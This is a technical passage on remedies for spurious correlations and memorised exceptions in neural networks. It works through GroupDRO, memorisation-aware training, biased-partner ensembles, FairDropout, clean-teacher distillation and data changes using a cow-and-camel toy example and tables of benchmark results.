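A ridge penalty and early stopping hold back the structured component as much as the memorising one, so neither makes memorising harder relative to learning the rule. Lowering the spike does, and this can be done by removing irrelevant input coordinates or by penalising only the parameters that store labels. Multiplying the penalty on those parameters by ten is the same as dividing ρ by ten, but in a trained network one rarely knows which parameters they are.

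The earlier example of cows and camels shows the difference. It had 900 typical training examples, 100 exceptions and ρ = 1,000. The model's output for a new exception was −0.28, but the correct sign is positive. Removing nine tenths of the noise coordinates cuts ρ to 100 and raises this output to 0.61. Adding a ridge penalty of 1,000 instead lowers it to −0.45.

A ridge penalty or early stopping can limit how much a model learns from wrong labels. Shrinking the model usually lowers the spike in test error, but it can leave the model too small to represent the rule it is meant to learn. Shrinking also does not by itself stop a model from using spurious features.

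### Group-robust training

GroupDRO, the best-known method of group-robust training, minimises the loss on the group where the model does worst instead of the average loss. It needs a group label for every training example, which means knowing the spurious feature and recording it. When Bayat and colleagues gave it group labels for both training and validation, it reached worst-group accuracies of 86.5% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA.

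GroupDRO works by giving more weight to the examples of the worst group, and a memorising component can cancel these weights. Suppose an example has weight w in a squared loss and the model has a ridge κ. Solving for the stored label first leaves an ordinary regression for the structured component, in which the example's weight is

$$\frac{w}{w\rho + \kappa}.$$

Without a ridge, this is 1/ρ for every example, whatever w is. The next table applies the formula to the cows and camels with ρ = 1,000. Each exception has w = 9, so that both groups count equally.

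| Ridge κ | Weight of an exception relative to a typical example | Output, new typical input | Output, new exception | Output, new exception, without reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 0.71 | −0.23 | −0.45 |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.29 | −0.07 | −0.48 |
| 100,000 | 8.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.15 |

Neither reweighting nor the ridge is enough here. Together they eventually give new exceptions the right sign, but by then the ridge has shrunk the outputs almost to zero. Lowering the spike as well makes the combination much more effective. With ρ = 100 and κ = 1,000, the outputs would be 0.66 for typical inputs and 0.43 for exceptions.

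According to Bayat and colleagues, networks trained with GroupDRO likewise often need an unusually strong weight penalty or early stopping.

### Memorisation-aware training

Group labels are often missing. Bayat and colleagues, whose theorem on memorised exceptions motivates the method, replace them with predictions from models that have not seen the example. Their memorisation-aware training (MAT) has five steps:

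1. Train two networks on random halves of the training set, using a procedure called Cross-Risk Minimization (XRM) that encourages them to rely on the spurious feature.
2. For each training example, take the output of the network that did not train on it and convert it to class probabilities.
3. Calibrate these probabilities by counting how often each held-out prediction goes with each true label.
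4. Train a new network f with the logarithms of the calibrated probabilities added to its logits, which are its outputs before conversion to probabilities.
5. Stop when worst-group accuracy on the validation set no longer improves.

The loss on example i in step 4 is

$$\ell\bigl(\operatorname{softmax}\bigl(f(x_i) + \log \bar p(\cdot \mid x_i)\bigr),\, y_i\bigr),$$

where p̄ is the calibrated held-out probability of each class. If the held-out prediction was right, the shift lowers the loss, so the example has less influence on training. If the prediction was wrong, the shift raises the loss.

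Suppose that the held-out predictions for cows and camels follow the background and are right 90% of the time. In ordinary training from zero output, every example starts with a loss slope of 0.5. Summed over the training set, the gradient is 500 for the weight on the core feature and 2,000 for the weight on the background, which has five times the scale. With the shift, typical examples start with a slope of 0.1 and exceptions with 0.9, so the slopes total 90 for the 900 typical examples and 90 for the 100 exceptions. These totals cancel in the gradient for the background weight and add up to 180 for the core weight.

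This balance is exact only at the start. Once the outputs are large, the shift has the same effect as a fixed weight of 9 on each exception and 1/9 on each typical example, and the previous calculation showed that fixed weights make no difference to an exact fit. Bayat and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 100 points in a plane and found that shifting the logits changed the resulting classifier, while reweighting did not. But their shift, unlike MAT's, grows with the size of the model's weights, so early stopping is probably important to MAT.

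The next table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. Just Train Twice (JTT) is an older method that gives extra weight to the examples a first model got wrong.

| Group labels available | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | GroupDRO | 86.5 | 88.3 |
| Validation only | Ordinary training | 72.6 | 47.2 |
| Validation only | JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| Validation only | MAT | 88.1 | 90.5 |
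| None | Ordinary training | 66.4 | 54.3 |
| None | GroupDRO with groups inferred by XRM | 88.1 | 89.1 |
| None | MAT | 88.1 | 89.9 |

MAT did much better than ordinary training in both settings. Without group labels, it did about as well as GroupDRO with inferred groups, which uses the same held-out mistakes, so most of the benefit may come from finding the exceptions and less from shifting the logits instead of reweighting. On CivilComments without group labels, though, MAT scored 68.1%, barely above ordinary training at 67.2% and below GroupDRO with inferred groups at 72.2%.

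The improvement can come with lower average accuracy. With validation labels, the average fell from 97.3% to 90.4% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 92.4% on CelebA. MAT would probably also give extra weight to mislabelled examples, since the predictions of held-out models don't match those labels either.

Comparisons between studies are unreliable because the baseline varies so much. On CelebA, ordinary training has a worst-group accuracy of 47.2% or 54.3% in this table, but Puli and colleagues reached 72.8% with the same method and well-chosen settings.

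### Training with a biased partner

If one can describe the spurious feature, a second model can absorb it on purpose. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a simple model that sees only the spurious feature. In answering questions about pictures, for example, it might see only the type of question. They then train the main model jointly with this fixed partner and use the main model alone at test time. If p is the main model's list of class probabilities and b is the partner's, the simplest version trains the combination

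$$\hat p = \operatorname{softmax}(\log p + \log b).$$

MAT has the same formula, with held-out predictions in place of b.

The cow-and-camel example, worked with squared loss, shows why the partner helps. The partner outputs +0.8 or −0.8 according to the background, which is the best prediction from the background alone. This leaves an error of 0.2 on each typical example and 1.8 on each exception. Fitting these errors with ρ = 1,000 gives a main model with a weight of 0.26 on the core feature and, in the earlier notation, a background contribution of −0.20.

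| Model used at test time | New typical input | New exception |
|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | 0.83 | −0.28 |
| Main model, after training with a partner | 0.06 | 0.46 |

The partner has already reduced the error on typical examples, so the main model gains little from learning the background again. The main model also overcorrects, treating each background as weak evidence against the label it usually appears with.

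The partner must absorb the spurious rule without memorising the exceptions to it. Absorbing the rule makes the errors on exceptions larger, which gives the main model more reason to learn the core feature. A partner that also memorises the exceptions fits every training label and leaves the main model no errors to learn from. Clark and colleagues reduce the risk of memorisation by using very simple partners, and Bayat and colleagues by using held-out predictions.

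Clark and colleagues added artificial tokens to MNLI, a set of sentence pairs with three possible labels, to find out when the method fails. In one version, the token matched the correct class only 3% of the time, so it usually ruled out one class. The partner model gave the correct class a probability of about 50% on almost every example. Reweighting by the partner's mistakes therefore gave nearly every example the same weight and did badly, while the ensembles could still subtract the token's effect.

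In another version, a second token showed whether the first was reliable. The main model could see this second token, but the partner could not. When the first token was unreliable, the main model learned to cancel the partner's prediction, and without the partner at test time this cancellation became an error. The main model gave the class named by the token an average probability of 22.5%, although an unbiased model would give it 33%. Clark and colleagues corrected this by letting the main model scale the partner's influence on each input:

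$$\hat p = \operatorname{softmax}\bigl(\log p + g(x)\log b\bigr).$$

The learned scale g(x) was close to zero when the token was unreliable, and the average probability rose to 34.5%. But in other tasks, the model sometimes set g to zero everywhere and learned the spurious feature. An extra penalty discourages this, but Clark and colleagues chose its strength on the test set, so the scores for that variant may be too high. They report gains of up to 12 percentage points on a visual question-answering test and 9 on a reading test with misleading sentences.

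### Giving memorised labels their own units

Another approach lets the network memorise, but in units that can later be removed. *FairDropout* (Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2025) adapts a form of dropout that Maini and colleagues had used on mislabelled images. At a chosen layer, every training example uses a common set of units plus its own fixed, random selection of the remaining units. At test time, the network uses only the common units. The method needs no group labels.

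Before designing the FairDropout layer, Nanfack and Belilovsky removed the units most critical to individual blond men in the CelebA training set. This raised accuracy on the worst test group in about 75% of cases. With FairDropout, worst-group test accuracy was about 45% while the example-specific units were on and about 80% after they were removed.

The fixed-kernel calculation does not explain this improvement. A pure spike is already zero on new inputs, so removing it changes nothing. A larger memorising component would also fit more of the exceptions' labels, and the common units would learn less from them. The stored labels must therefore have affected predictions on new photographs, as they did in Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments. Removing the units may also have made the network predict "blond" more often, which would improve accuracy on blond men whatever the network had learned.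 Removing randomly chosen units or moving the decision threshold would be a useful control.

The next table shows worst-group accuracy (%) on three other datasets when neither the training nor the validation data has group labels. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs with indoor or outdoor backgrounds, MultiNLI contains sentence pairs in which negation words are the spurious feature, and MIMIC-CXR contains chest X-rays. DFR retrains only the output layer on balanced data.

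| Method | MetaShift | MultiNLI | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.1 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| GroupDRO, with classes in place of groups | 83.1 | 64.1 | 67.4 |
| DFR | 81.4 | 63.8 | 67.1 |
| FairDropout | 85.9 | 70.3 | 70.6 |
| FairDropout, then DFR | 87.7 | 71.8 | 70.3 |

FairDropout gained 2 to 4 points over ordinary training, while GroupDRO lost most of its benefit without group labels. On Waterbirds, DFR scored 89.0% and FairDropout 77.8%, perhaps because features from pretraining already suit that dataset. Results also depend heavily on the settings. When Nanfack and Belilovsky increased the common units from 20% to 50% of the layer, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 71.7% to 56.1%. The best setting is hard to identify without group labels.

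### A clean teacher or a better shortcut

If every training example has the same relation between the spurious feature and the label, there are no exceptions to reweight, so the missing information has to come from another source. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) train a teacher network on a small set of images without the shortcut. They then train a student network on a larger set with an artificial shortcut, such as a small square added to scans that show disease. The student learns to match both the labels and the teacher's class probabilities. Small classifiers attached to intermediate layers let it match the teacher at several depths.

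One test used chest X-rays with and without pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The teacher had 20% of the training images. The table shows the gap in detection rate, in percentage points, between scans where the shortcut matched the label and scans where it did not. The shortcut matched the label in 95% of training images, except in the last row, where there was no shortcut.

| Training method | Noise over the whole image | Square in a fixed place | Square in a random place |
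|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 91.2 | 79.1 |
| GroupDRO | 98.6 | 97.8 | 70.2 |
| JTT | 98.2 | 94.6 | 67.3 |
| CutMix | 97.5 | 32.5 | 14.2 |
| Distillation from a clean teacher | 37.2 | 8.9 | 4.7 |
| Ordinary, on clean images | 13.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The method also worked when the shortcut agreed with the label in all the student's training images. With the fixed square, the student's AUC was 0.747 on a test set where the square was equally common in both classes, compared with 0.533 for ordinary training and 0.755 for training on clean images. Matching only the teacher's final output gave 0.640, so matching the intermediate layers was important.

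The comparison gives distillation an advantage, because only this method had access to clean images and Boland and colleagues did not tune the others for their data. Their comparison tables also omit the teacher's scores, so it is unclear how much the student improved on the teacher. Even so, a teacher trained on only 56 skin-lesion images substantially reduced the student's reliance on the shortcut. The clean set must be free of shortcuts, though, because the student's results became noticeably worse when noise or a fixed square appeared on just 5% of the teacher's diseased scans.

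*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022) relies instead on knowing which part of the input probably contains the core feature, such as the foreground of a photograph or the latest frame of a driving video. A small network makes a rough prediction from this part, and the main network receives that prediction along with the full input. The rough prediction is also a shortcut, but a better one than the spurious feature.

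Their toy experiment tests the idea on almost disjoint supports, training on [0, 1] and testing on [1, 2]. The training labels follow 1.5x⁵ + 2x with a little noise, and 1.5x⁴ + 2x is nearly the same curve on [0, 1]. The table shows the root-mean-square error.

| Extra input | Error on [0, 1], true curve | Error on [1, 2], true curve | Error on [1, 2], other curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always 0) | 0.101 | 18.126 | 8.838 |
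| x⁴ | 0.100 | 9.062 | 0.258 |
| x⁵ | 0.100 | 0.243 | 9.075 |

All three networks do equally well on the training interval, and the extra input determines which curve each follows outside it. With x⁴, the network follows the wrong curve almost exactly, so the method is only as reliable as the knowledge used to choose the input.

### Changing the data

New exceptions help because they weaken the spurious correlation and give the structured component more examples of the core feature. The next table compares several changes to the cow-and-camel data, with ρ still at 1,000 and no ridge.

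| Training set | Typical examples | Exceptions | Output for a new exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 100 | −0.28 |
| Nine exact copies of each exception | 900 | 900 | −0.28 |
| Typical examples discarded | 100 | 100 | 0.17 |
| Ten times the data, same correlation | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.61 |
| New exceptions collected | 900 | 900 | 0.64 |

Adding exact copies of examples doesn't help because the memorising component gives every copy the same stored value. Discarding typical examples removes the correlation, but it also removes most of the evidence for the core feature. Collecting 800 new exceptions helps slightly more than collecting 9,000 new examples with the old correlation.

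Altering existing examples takes less effort, but it has to disrupt the feature the model wrongly relies on. In experiments by Boland and colleagues, CutMix, which replaces a region of one image with a patch from another, greatly reduced the effect of the squares but not that of noise spread over the whole image. Random patches can also hide small signs of disease. Clark and colleagues point out that generated examples that resemble a particular test can easily raise the score on that test. A second test is therefore needed to check whether the improvement is more general.

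For disjoint tests, the training data should vary whatever will be new in deployment, such as symbols or hospitals. Checking how each addition changes the correlations in the data is also worthwhile, because even a correctly labelled example can introduce a spurious one, as the blue circle did earlier.

### From a test result to a remedy

The choice should start from separate scores for the training exceptions, new exceptions and disjoint inputs.

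| Test result | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fit in training, poor i.i.d. score | Memorisation, or too few examples of the rule | More data, fewer irrelevant inputs, a ridge tuned on validation data |
| Good i.i.d. score, training exceptions right, new exceptions wrong | A spurious feature with memorised exceptions | GroupDRO with a strong penalty or early stopping if there are group labels, MAT if there are none |
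| Good i.i.d. score, training and new exceptions both wrong | A spurious feature without memorisation | Reweighting, a biased partner or a loss that limits the margin |
| Errors when the spurious feature changes, and no exceptions in training | Labels that cannot separate the two features | New exceptions, a clean teacher or knowledge of the key inputs |
| Errors on new symbols or combinations, with no spurious feature found | A structured component that does not link them to the training inputs | More varied training inputs, or an architecture that can compare symbols |
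| Right sign or order on disjoint inputs, but outputs too small | A rule that is only partly learned | More examples of the rule, or a lower spike |

Removing memorised labels does harm if the model has to recall individual facts. In the fixed-feature models of Farné and colleagues, the ridge penalty that worked best for learning the rule made the model forget many facts, and FairDropout would lose any fact stored in the units it removes. Adding a separate store for facts after the network has learned the rule can avoid this conflict, because the stored labels then cannot remove the errors that the structured component learns from. Bayat and colleagues mention one such method, ResMem, which uses nearest-neighbour regression to fit a network's remaining errors.

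Most of the scores in this section come from tests on groups that also occur in the training data. Even the rarest groups in Waterbirds and CelebA do, and CelebA's training set includes 1,387 blond men. Higher worst-group accuracy on these datasets shows that a model makes better use of rare examples, but not how it will handle a kind of input that never occurred in training. The fully correlated medical images and the toy regression do involve such inputs, and the remedies there worked by adding information that the training labels lacked.

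The final score for any remedy should come from exceptions or disjoint inputs that were not used to choose it. This is difficult when groups are small. With 50 new exceptions, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, which is larger than FairDropout's gains over ordinary training in the table above.
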